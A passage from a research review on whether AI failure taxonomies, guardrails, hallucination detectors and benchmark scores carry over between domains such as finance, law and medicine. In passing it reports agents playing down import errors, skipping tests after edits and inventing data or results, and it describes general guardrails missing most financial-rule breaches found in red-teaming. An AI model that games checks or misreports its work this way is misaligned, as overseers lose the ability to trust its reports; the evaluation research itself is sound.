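| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 10 | 16 | 18 | Drifts from attack to defence in a security task |
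| MMLU-Pro | Science and engineering questions | 6 | 0 | 10 | Violates a physical law |
| TheoremQA | Graduate-level mathematics | 4 | 0 | 9 | Stops partway and gives an intermediate result as the answer |
| DROP | Reading a passage and calculating from it | 4 | 0 | 10 | Gets an arithmetic operation wrong |
| Marketplace | Simulated trading | 6 | 2 | 6 | Uses its bargaining position poorly |

For the full lists, the mean overlap between two settings was 0.14. Two lists of 20 codes with five in common would score about the same:

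$$J = \frac{5}{20 + 20 - 5} = \frac{5}{35} \approx 0.14$$

A quarter of each list also appears in the other, which sounds like more overlap than a score of 0.14. If the lists shared half their codes, the score would still be only 10/30, or 0.33.

The mean rose to 0.47 when the developers compared only system-level codes, but the pairs varied widely. MMLU-Pro, a set of science questions, and Marketplace, a trading simulation, had the same system-level failures and scored 1.00. Frontier-CS and DROP scored 0.00. Frontier-CS had little in common with any other setting because most of its system-level codes concerned tools and software dependencies. Excluding it would raise the mean to 0.62.

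In a third comparison, the developers mapped each full list onto a preset list of common failures, including format violations, looping and running out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The mean overlap was 0.50.

The developers report that domain-specific codes never recurred between settings, which limits the overall overlap score even for the best-matched pair. MMLU-Pro has 16 codes and Marketplace has 14. If they share all six system-level codes and nothing else, they have 6 of 24 distinct codes in common, an overlap of 0.25.

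### How much of the difference comes from the method?

AdaMAST drafts domain-specific codes in a separate stage, so it is likely to find some. ErrorAtlas has the opposite bias, since its naming rule keeps domains out of the category names. Some of AdaMAST's domain-specific codes look like they could apply in other domains. DROP's arithmetic error would be a computation error in ErrorAtlas, and a miscalculated dose could belong there too. TheoremQA's code for stopping partway through a proof is classed as domain-specific, while Terminal-Bench has a system-level criterion for ending a task too early. Another reader might count these two as a match.

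The mapping by Shekkizhar and colleagues shows how much such decisions matter. Their 20 modes and MAST's 14 can produce quite different overlap scores under different rules for matching. Several of the 20 correspond to the same MAST mode, so the table counts each MAST mode only once:

| Which pairs count as a match | Matches | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only modes that are the same | 5 | 5/29 = 0.17 |
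| Also more acute forms of a MAST mode | 8 | 8/26 = 0.31 |
| Also modes whose meaning changes | 9 | 9/25 = 0.36 |

The highest score is more than double the lowest, although all the scores come from the same lists. A researcher who wanted to stress continuity could also report that 13 of the 20 new modes (65%) have some counterpart in MAST.

Differences in list length also limit the overlap. Terminal-Bench has 44 codes and TheoremQA has 13, so their overlap could not exceed 13/44, or 0.30, even if every TheoremQA code had a match. Based on the counts in the table of settings, the highest possible mean for the six settings is about 0.64. An overlap of 0.14 is still low compared with that maximum, but less extreme than it looks on a scale that runs to 1.

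Role-specific codes account for part of the difference in taxonomy length, and they mostly reflect how engineers designed the system. The three question-answering settings have none, while Frontier-CS has 13 because its team includes agents that solve, review and classify problems. With these codes included, the overlap between Frontier-CS and TheoremQA can't exceed 13/25, or 0.52. Without them, the ceiling is 12/13, or 0.92. A hospital that added a reviewing agent to its chatbot would probably get new role-specific codes too, even if its patients and their illnesses stayed the same.

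Knowing how much two lists for the same domain overlap would help interpret the 0.14 overlap between domains, but the comparison of six settings can't show this. Lists built for TheoremQA from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces had 13, 17, 16 and 21 codes. Even if the longest list contained everything in the shortest, their overlap would be only 13/21, or 0.62, and the real figure could be much lower. If AdaMAST's lists for a single domain typically overlap by about 0.5, then 0.14 is a real drop, but if they overlap by only 0.2, the domain explains very little.

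Some of the differences may come from rare failures that appeared in only one sample. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that finding five more kinds of failure takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. These figures assume that the number of kinds found grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, a postulate they calibrate on a few published taxonomies. If discovery is nearly this slow, two short taxonomies could differ in their rare categories even if their domains had exactly the same failures.

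Jaccard overlap also gives rare codes as much weight as common ones. In the AdaMAST runs that the developers examined, the most common fifth of the codes accounted for roughly 60–80% of all labels. If two lists of 20 codes shared five, and each of those five accounted for 12% of the failures in both settings, the overlap would be only 0.14, but the shared codes would cover 60% of the failures. The olympiad experiment suggests that the shared portion may be smaller, since system-level codes made up only about 28% of the labels there.

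The higher scores also need some caution. The developers chose the preset list behind the 0.50, and the score ignores codes that match nothing on it. A preset list whose only entry was "wrong output" would give every pair a score of 1.00. But 0.50 is not very high for a list of failures chosen because they are common. If looping, format violations and the other listed failures were universal, nearly every setting should have nearly all of them.

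The system-level scores also don't fit the published code counts. TheoremQA and DROP have four system-level codes each and a reported overlap of 0.50. Two lists of four codes would score 0.33 with two matches and 0.60 with three, so no number of matches gives 0.50. The developers may have grouped some codes before comparing them, or used other versions of the lists. Either could change the 0.47.

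All six settings are benchmarks or simulations, and none is medicine, law or intelligence analysis. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, but they differ greatly from judging threat reports. The settings also lack much of what distinguishes professional domains, such as court decisions that were later overruled or sources planted by an adversary. Lists for medicine and law could therefore overlap less than the lists for these six settings do. They could also overlap more, since both fields involve reading documents and giving advice, while Frontier-CS and Marketplace have almost nothing in common.

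### The five domains side by side

Without a direct test, the best available comparison is between the definitions in the existing taxonomies. The table below uses those definitions to match categories from all five domains. The matches are interpretations, and no independent raters have checked them.

The last three columns compare only the domains that have an entry in the row. "Name" shows whether those domains use the same word or a close synonym. "Definition" shows whether an evaluator could keep the same rule and change only the facts it refers to. "Remedy" shows whether the same fix would work, and "method only" means the approach carries over but needs the new domain's own data or standards.

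| Failure | General use | Medicine | Law | Cybersecurity | Intelligence analysis | Name | Definition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something needed is missing | Missing required element | Omission | Omission of exceptions | Omitted protection | Missing alternative | Yes | Yes | Method only |
| A source or fact is invented | Factual error | Evidence fabrication | Fabricated case | – | – | Partly | Partly | Method only |
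| A calculation is wrong | Computation error | Wrong dose or schedule | – | – | – | No | Partly | Yes |
| Information is out of date | – | Outdated advice | Overruled case | Temporal contradiction | – | No | Yes | Method only |
| The answer suits a different setting | – | Wrong group of patients | Wrong jurisdiction | Environmental unawareness | – | No | Yes | Method only |
| The investigation stops too soon | – | Premature closure | – | Empty search taken as proof of safety | – | No | Yes | Method only |
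| Contrary evidence is mishandled | – | Anchoring | – | Conflicting reports | Ignored contrary evidence | No | Partly | No |
| A claim goes beyond its source | – | – | Misgrounding | – | Judgement presented as fact | No | Partly | No |
| The request is misread | Specification misinterpretation | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty is misstated | – | – | – | – | Misstated uncertainty | – | – | – |

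On this reading, the taxonomies share definitions more often than names. "Overruled case" and "outdated advice" have no words in common, but both describe something that was once correct and no longer is. A program that compared only the names would miss this match and most of the others in the table.

Remedies carry over less well. Only the remedy for calculation errors clearly does, since a Python interpreter can do the arithmetic for a dose as easily as for a maths problem. It would not help if the dose was wrong because the model had used an old guideline. Every domain can check whether its sources are still current, but each needs its own equivalent of a citator.

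The match between misgrounding and "judgement presented as fact" is the loosest. Both are claims that go further than their source supports. A lawyer can fix this by cutting the claim back to what the court decided. An intelligence analyst often has to go beyond the sources, so the right fix may be to keep the claim, label it as a judgement and explain the reasoning.

The domains would also look more alike if some rows were merged, and more different if some were split. Out-of-date information and answers for the wrong setting could form a single category of advice that is correct elsewhere or at another time. Omission could split into many categories, because spotting a missing drug warning takes different expertise from spotting a missing rival hypothesis.

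A dash means only that the taxonomies considered here have no clear entry for the failure. General chatbots do give out-of-date answers, but ErrorAtlas would probably count them as factual errors. Models can misread doctors' questions as easily as anyone else's, but the clinical lists might record the result as an omission or a wrong recommendation.

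## What is lost when one domain's categories or detectors are used in another?

Failure lists written for different kinds of tasks share few categories, but that doesn't show that using the wrong list does harm. An agent might still get useful hints from a list written for other work. To measure any harm, researchers have to swap lists or detectors between domains and see whether the results get worse.

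### Swapping failure lists

Cemri and colleagues made two such swaps with AdaMAST's lists. In the first, a search program repeatedly redesigned a team of agents that answered science and engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In each round, a language model read a diagnosis of the team's failures, worded in the terms of the list, and rewrote the team's code. The final accuracy depended on the list:

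| Source of the failure list | Accuracy on science questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Science questions (the matching list) | 37.8 |
| Graduate-level mathematics | 35.6 |
| Competitive programming | 33.3 |

In science, using the mathematics list instead of the science list lowered the score by 2.2 points, and using the programming list lowered it by 4.5. The larger drop makes sense, since mathematics is closer to science than programming is. But the programming list, unlike the science one, has many codes for particular agent roles, so some of the drop may come from differences in how the agents were organised rather than in the subject.

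Both losses are also small for a test of this size. The MMLU-Pro set has 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 points in a single run, and Cemri and colleagues don't report how many runs they averaged. In their main experiment, the matching list reached 42.5% on the same benchmark, which differs from its score here by more than either loss.

The main experiment also included a search without a list, in which the model wrote free-form comments on the failures. This search reached 35.0%. If the two experiments are comparable, a list from the wrong domain worked about as well as no list.

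In the second swap, the list only helped to choose among finished runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers had five recorded attempts at each. A judge had to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded, without access to the outcome. The table shows how often it picked a successful attempt by each of two agents:

| Source of the failure list | Terminus-2 (%) | Claude Code (%) |
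|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (the matching list) | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Olympiad problems | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Competitive programming | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| Science questions | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| No selection (average attempt) | 61.8 | 57.5 |

One task is worth about 1.1 points, so every wrong list came within about two tasks of the matching one. (A third agent, ForgeCode, was already close to the best possible score, so its results say little.)

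The wrong lists did so well because the judge didn't have to use them. It turned the failure codes into scoring questions and combined these with 20 simple signals, such as the length of the trace or the number of retries. A selection program then kept only the questions and signals that best separated successes from failures on the other tasks, whose outcomes were known. It could drop a question about counting errors in combinatorics, for example, if the question didn't help.

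Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers cut the matching list from 44 failure codes to five, the judge still scored 73.0% with Terminus-2. Judging by their names, three of the four signals that the program kept were simple counts. In the redesign experiment, no program filtered the diagnosis before the model that rewrote the code read it, so an irrelevant failure code could prompt a useless change.

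### What a good general list already buys

The same researchers compared AdaMAST's lists with their fixed list, MAST. Here, each induced list came from the same kind of work as the test:

| Test | No failure list (%) | MAST (%) | Induced list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, SWE-agent | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Software repair, Claude Code | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Redesigning agents for olympiad problems | 87.9 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
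| Choosing runs, Terminus-2 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Choosing runs, Claude Code | 61.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

The induced list came first in every row, but often by very little. Its lead over MAST was one repair out of 50 with SWE-agent and five out of 150 attempts with Claude Code. On the much larger olympiad test, the lead was 16 out of 655 problems. Each list also guided only one search, and a second search might have found a different design.

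MAST provided much of the induced list's benefit in software repair. SWE-agent fixed 50% of the problems by itself and 60% when it had to stop and review its work in free text. Giving it MAST's failure modes to look for added 8 points, and the induced list added 2 more. With Claude Code, MAST accounted for half of the gain. In the olympiad test, MAST accounted for 1.6 of the 4 points that the induced list gained over free-form comments.

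MAST was less dependable for choosing runs. It helped a lot with Claude Code, but with Terminus-2 it did worse than using no list. The lists for olympiad problems and science questions fitted the domain no better than MAST and still beat it, so poor fit doesn't explain this result. One possible reason is that many of MAST's failure modes describe teamwork, which matters less when a single agent does the work.

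Cemri and colleagues suggest that the gain with Claude Code came from the specific names in the induced list. They cite the run they analysed, in which cases of the agent playing down import errors fell from four to one, and cases of it skipping tests after an edit fell from two to one. But both fell by the same amount with MAST, so the general list was just as good at preventing them.

### Guardrails in a financial firm

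Guardrails are a harder test of borrowing across domains because a guardrail often has to decide by itself whether to block a message. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues tested how well general-purpose guardrails worked in finance in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). The team, most of them at Bloomberg, first wrote a taxonomy of content risks based on financial rules. It includes leaks of confidential information, market abuse, defamation and "financial services impartiality", which covers investment advice and recommendations of brokers.

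A question like "Should I buy SPY today?", about a popular stock fund, is harmless in general chat, but whether a firm's chatbot may answer it depends on the firm. Advice is the core business of an investment manager, but a software vendor that gives it could become subject to financial regulation. A general taxonomy can't settle this because it doesn't account for who runs the chatbot. For example, the taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry group, allows financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer.

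The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people tried to get unsafe answers from financial question-answering systems. At least three annotators labelled each message, and by majority vote they marked 5,898 of the 10,400 user inputs as unsafe. Subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a guardrail should let through.

The team ran four guardrails with their original categories and again with financial categories added to their instructions. This table covers the 930 inputs that breached the impartiality rules. A flag counts towards recall even if the guardrail gave the wrong reason:

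| Guardrail | Recall, original categories | Recall, financial categories added | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged after the addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 5.2 |
| AEGIS | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.00 | 0.73 | 32.8 |

Only ShieldGemma caught most of the breaches, but it also flagged about a third of the ordinary questions. Few firms could use a chatbot that blocked that many legitimate questions.

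Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the guardrails had learned their original categories too firmly in training for a new definition in the instructions to change much. Adding categories also cut Llama Guard's recall on violence, weapons, drugs and similar content from 0.23 to 0.01.

### Did the guardrails also miss familiar risks?

Gehrmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that the guardrails missed financial examples of risks they were built to detect. They compared each guardrail's published F1 score on its own test set with its score on "social media headline risk", which covers violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 0.94 to 0.34, ShieldGemma's from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS's from 0.76 to 0.58.

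Part of this drop comes from the measure, because F1 depends on how common unsafe content is in the test. Suppose a guardrail catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Its F1 is 0.86 if half the messages are unsafe but only 0.71 if one in ten is. Headline risks made up about a tenth of the Bloomberg inputs, so a guardrail would score lower there than on a balanced test even if both rates stayed the same.

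The category is also broader than the risks the guardrails were built for, with examples that include a question about who would win a cage match between two people. The team argues that definitions don't explain most of the drop, citing a question about whether the Indian government is corrupt, which every guardrail missed. But missing that question isn't clearly a failure to detect violence, weapons or drugs. The team also found that the guardrails generally caught inputs that closely matched their original categories.

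The guardrails probably did lose some ability on familiar risks, but the fall in F1 overstates how much. Both versions of Llama Guard missed a question about where to buy a gun at a mall, although the other guardrails caught it. With their original categories, the four guardrails had a recall of only 0.23 to 0.46 on headline risks, and recall, unlike F1, doesn't depend on how common the risk is.

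### Have newer guardrails closed the gap?

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails across eight domains. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies, had language models write messages that broke each rule, and paired these with safe messages on the same topics. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the guardrails:

| Guardrail | Social media (messaging) | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
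|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The two best guardrails in this table did better in finance than on social media. This may not contradict the Bloomberg results, because *POLY-GUARD*'s financial risks are mostly fraud, insider trading, money laundering and disinformation. A general guardrail is more likely to flag a request for help with a crime than an ordinary investment question that a particular firm must not answer. General guardrails may therefore cover a domain's crimes much better than its professional rules.

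The best of the 19 guardrails scored 64.0 on code. A guardrail that flagged everything would score about 67, because about half of *POLY-GUARD*'s messages are unsafe. The best guardrail was still more useful than one that blocked every request, but it missed almost half of the unsafe messages.

Upgrading a detector can also reduce its coverage outside its main domain. Between Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, the score on social media messages rose from 49.7 to 62.1, but the score on rules from the GDPR, the European data protection law, fell from 64.4 to 6.0.

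Some newer guardrails read a written policy each time they check a message, so developers don't have to retrain them for each domain. This goes further than *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which lets users switch existing categories on or off and adjust their sensitivity. A bank could use *OpenGuardrails* to turn off a category it didn't need, but not to define market abuse.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to judge agents' actions against policies of up to 100 rules. One version was right 89.3% of the time on the team's own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, a separate test. The drop suggests that even a guardrail trained to follow new policies may do best on material like its training data, though the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

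*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrail models as still often poorly aligned with customised policies. Speed is also an obstacle, since guardrails that reason step by step are more accurate but run more than ten times slower, according to *LPG* (2026).

A guardrail can also score well without using the policy, by flagging whatever is usually unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a good test for this, which pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite decisions and gives credit only if the guardrail gets both right. In finance, an equivalent text test could pair "Should I buy SPY today?" with the policies of an investment manager and a software vendor. Apparently nobody has published such a test or repeated the Bloomberg study with guardrails that take a policy as input, so it isn't clear how much of the gap remains.

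### Moving a hallucination detector

Hallucination detectors give the clearest measurements of transfer because researchers can train the same detector on two domains and compare the results. Many detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is false.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical ones. They also trained the same probes on BioASQ's own training questions. The table gives AUC, on which chance scores 0.5. SAPLMA is an established probe and QAOD is the team's own:

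| Language model | SAPLMA, biomedical training | SAPLMA, general training | QAOD, biomedical training | QAOD, general training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA's score fell by 0.17 to 0.26 when it was trained on the wrong domain, while QAOD's fell by about 0.02. With Qwen3 14B, SAPLMA went from being a useful detector to only slightly better than chance.

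QAOD tries to remove information about the topic before the probe looks for signs of a false answer. The language model represents the question and the answer as long lists of numbers, $h_Q$ and $h_A$. QAOD subtracts the part of the answer that points in the same direction as the question:

$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

If the question were (1, 0) and the answer (3, 2), the remainder would be (0, 2). The probe receives only this remainder, which changed less than the full answer did between general and biomedical questions. With Qwen3 30B, a version of QAOD without the subtraction still reached 0.72, compared with SAPLMA's 0.64, so QAOD's method for selecting which activity to read probably helps too.

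A detector that needs no training carries nothing over from another field. SINdex, for example, has the model answer each question ten times and checks whether the answers agree. On BioASQ, it scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than QAOD with general training for all four language models. A hospital without labelled examples might therefore do slightly better with SINdex, if it could run the model ten times for every question.

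Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, found a similar pattern across six datasets of trivia, common sense, reading, conversation and maths. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other five. SAPLMA, one of the trained probes, averaged 0.57 to 0.58, depending on the language model, while InterrogateLLM, which needs no training, averaged 0.65 to 0.70. Trained detectors usually do better than untrained ones in the domain they were trained on, so the change of domain reversed the usual order.

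The team's own method, SpikeScore, averaged 0.75 to 0.79 while still using SAPLMA. It continues the conversation for up to 20 turns, scores each turn with SAPLMA, and looks for the sharpest spike in the scores. This may transfer better because a new domain can raise or lower all the scores without changing the size of the spikes. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 contain the same spike as 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. It requires a long extra conversation for every answer it checks.

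Transfer can fail in a worse way, when a warning sign in one domain indicates a correct answer in another. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested several detectors, including INTRYGUE, on six sources of questions. INTRYGUE scored 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, a test of reading and calculation, whichever source the researchers used to set it up. Scores below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

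In the same study, no detector scored above 0.53 on questions about company finances, which is not much better than chance. The tests apparently included detectors set up on those same questions, so transfer alone doesn't explain the low scores. Each source had only 138 to 166 examples, so small differences between detectors mean little.

### Which uses tolerate a borrowed list?

A borrowed list does little harm when something in the new domain can correct it. The program that chose among runs had the outcomes of other command-line tasks, so it could drop unhelpful codes. An agent repairing software can compare each suggested failure with the code it has just written, and it wastes only a little effort if the failure isn't there. Using a borrowed list to redesign a whole system is probably riskier, because a bad suggestion can change how the system handles every later task.

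Borrowing a detector or guardrail from another domain is riskiest when it is the only check. When a guardrail misses a breach, the message goes through just as a safe one would, so the firm may not find out until a customer or a regulator complains. QAOD shows that a detector can still work in a new domain, but a firm would need labelled examples from its own work to confirm that its detector does.

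A borrowed list of failure categories is also poorly suited to counting failures, even if it works well for choosing runs. The olympiad list helped to pick successful command-line runs, but one of its codes is for miscounting in combinatorics problems. An engineer who used the list to report what went wrong in the failed runs would learn very little about what to fix.

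## Do failure rates and test scores carry over from one domain to another?

Hospital staff who read about a model's error rate in law might want to know whether to expect the same rate in their own work, and whether the model that did best in law will also do best in medicine. Testing the same models in several domains helps to separate these two questions.

### One benchmark, four domains

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation began with a question from the benchmark, and a language model playing the user asked two more. In the first three domains, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then searched for each source and read it. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim, as in misgrounding.

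Coding needed a different definition, because programmers rarely cite sources for their code. The judge looked for packages, functions or function arguments that do not exist, and counted the whole response as hallucinated if it found even one. The coding figures are therefore shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims, and the two can differ widely. If each claim had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of responses with five claims would contain at least one error.

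The table gives hallucination rates for ten of the 15 configurations tested without web search, and for the two tested with it:

| Model | Legal cases (%) | Research questions (%) | Medical guidelines (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
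| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

The rates do not carry over. Across all 15 configurations without search, the average rate was 55% for legal cases and 88% for both research questions and medical guidelines, even though all three were scored the same way.

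The gap does not show that models are safer in law, because it may reflect how obscure the material was. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the Stanford study of legal research tools, and many concern rules that any textbook covers. They had GPT-5-mini write the medical questions from published guidelines, and they based half of the research questions on papers with 30 citations or fewer. They also compared the judge with human annotators only on research questions, so some of the gap could come from the judge being stricter about guidelines than about court decisions.

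The order of the models carries over much better. Rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, are between 0.88 and 0.96 for pairs of the legal, research and medical domains. They fall to between 0.72 and 0.86 for pairs that include coding. DeepSeek-Reasoner ranks last in coding but near the middle in the other three domains. Coding's different scoring method may explain part of this.

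Adding web search changed the models' ranking more than changing the domain did. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had lower failure rates than Claude Opus 4.5 in law, research and medicine, but a higher rate in coding. With search, all four results reversed. A hospital that chose between these two models using the results without search could therefore pick the worse one for a chatbot that searches the web.

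On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong or nonexistent source to about 7% for both models. But the cited source still did not support 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 30% of Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues suggest this difference comes from the models' choice of sources. GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages.

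The effect of a longer conversation also depended on the domain. When models had to cite sources, hallucination rates rose in later turns, partly because the models repeated their own earlier false references. In coding, the rates fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 350 short questions about arts, geography, history, research and science. They found no clear dependence on domain. Whether the subject was obscure or invented mattered more. Models often guessed when asked about real but little-known artworks and papers, and more often declined to answer when the item did not exist. The obscurity of the questions may therefore be a better predictor of a model's error rate in a new domain than the domain itself.

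### Invented references by discipline

The share of academic references that could not be confirmed also varied by field in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). Naser asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three scholarly databases for all 69,557 references they produced. The share without a confirmed match was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

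Naser attributes the differences to training data. AI researchers post much of their work freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so the training data probably includes far more of the AI literature. All ten models also did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones, which fits this explanation because recent papers have had less time to appear in training data. But Naser did not measure how much of each field's literature the models were trained on.

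Uneven coverage in the databases could produce the same pattern. Naser added one of them, Semantic Scholar, partly because it covers computer science and biomedicine, the two fields with the lowest rates. If the databases cover structural engineering less well, more of that field's real papers will look invented.

Many of the references counted as hallucinated were probably real. Naser's program scored each match from 0 to 100 and required at least 80 to count a reference as real, but 58.3% of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79. In a sample of 75 references from this range, a model with web search classified 71 as real. Counting every reference in this range as real would cut the overall rate from about 42% to 17%. The rates by field use the strict threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gap between AI and structural engineering would remain under a looser one.

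The ranking of models can also depend on which citation failure the test counts. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-nano did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, with failure rates of 23% and 57%. On *HALLUHARD*'s research questions it did slightly worse, at 97% against 93%. Naser checked only whether a reference existed, while Fan and colleagues also checked whether it supported the claim. A model that names famous papers but misdescribes them could therefore do well in Naser's audit and badly on *HALLUHARD*. However, the looser threshold narrows the gap in Naser's audit to 18% against 23%, so neither test separates these two models by much.

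### Knowing a rule and applying it

Two domains can have the same overall error rate and still need different remedies, because the mix of failures can differ. *KLEAR* tests this by changing what a question demands while keeping the knowledge behind it fixed. For example, suppose a tax rule has an exception for charities. A recall question could ask for the sales threshold at which a business must register. A harder question could describe a charity's shop with sales above that threshold and ask whether it must register. Both questions depend on the same rule, but only the second requires deciding whether the exception applies.

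When three Korean models got recall questions wrong, 69.8% of the errors were failures of knowledge and 21.1% were failures to apply it. The researchers then built 30 sets of questions. Within each set, the questions relied on the same knowledge but came in three levels of difficulty. Application failures rose from 37.3% of errors at the easiest level to 60.0% at the middle level and 76.9% at the hardest, while knowledge failures fell from 41.8% at the easiest level to 14.3% at the hardest.

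Missing knowledge explained only part of the models' errors. Even when given the facts they needed, seven of the eight models in a wider test scored only between 62.7% and 94.3% at the hardest level. Explaining how the facts related to one another raised every model's score by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers chose the questions and how GPT-5.4 labeled the failures. The researchers started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered wrongly, and discarded new ones that a weaker model could answer. But the controlled comparison is good evidence that the mix of failures can change within a single subject. A law firm that relied on an exam of legal facts might conclude that its model needed a better database, even though its lawyers' questions mostly require applying rules to a client's case.

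Professional tasks change the mix again. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, mostly from projects that professionals had completed. They sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7:

| Type of failure | Share (%) | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47 | Wrong strategy (30), stopping early or leaving out deliverables (17) |
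| Understanding | 31 | Gaps in domain knowledge (25), invented data or results (6) |
| Execution | 22 | Wrong output format (10), programming errors (8), trouble with graphical software (4) |

Sun and colleagues' definitions do not support their conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. They reach it by adding the first two groups together, but they define an approach failure as one in which the agent "understood the domain but chose the wrong plan", which leaves only the 25% for missing knowledge. Even that figure may be too high, since the instructions assigned an error to missing knowledge whenever a domain expert would have avoided it. The labels are also rough estimates, because GPT-4o chose them from summaries written by another model.

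One radiology task shows how an agent can fail without inventing anything. The agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked the abnormal area better. It produced all three required files but scored 0.33 out of 1, and the log shows detailed inspection of only a few images. More medical knowledge would not have helped much if the agent did not look at the X-rays.

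Scores dropped sharply even between tests that use the same tools. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but 23.3% on the Agents' Last Exam tasks that agents can attempt from a command line. Those tasks need longer sessions and come from many more fields. An engineer who knew only the Terminal-Bench score would have overestimated how much of the professional work the agent could finish.

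### Why benchmark scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models released between 2019 and 2025 on eight benchmarks, which covered subjects as different as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. All 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82.

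Psychologists found the same pattern in human intelligence tests more than a century ago and summarised it with a single *general factor*. Krakauer estimated one for models with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If each pair of $K$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, that combination would account for this share:

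$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.88 between benchmarks. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain 20%.

Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a figure of 65.6% from an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. These findings are the best evidence for using general scores in a new domain. If one underlying ability drives most results, a hospital could learn a good deal about a model's medical performance from non-medical tests.

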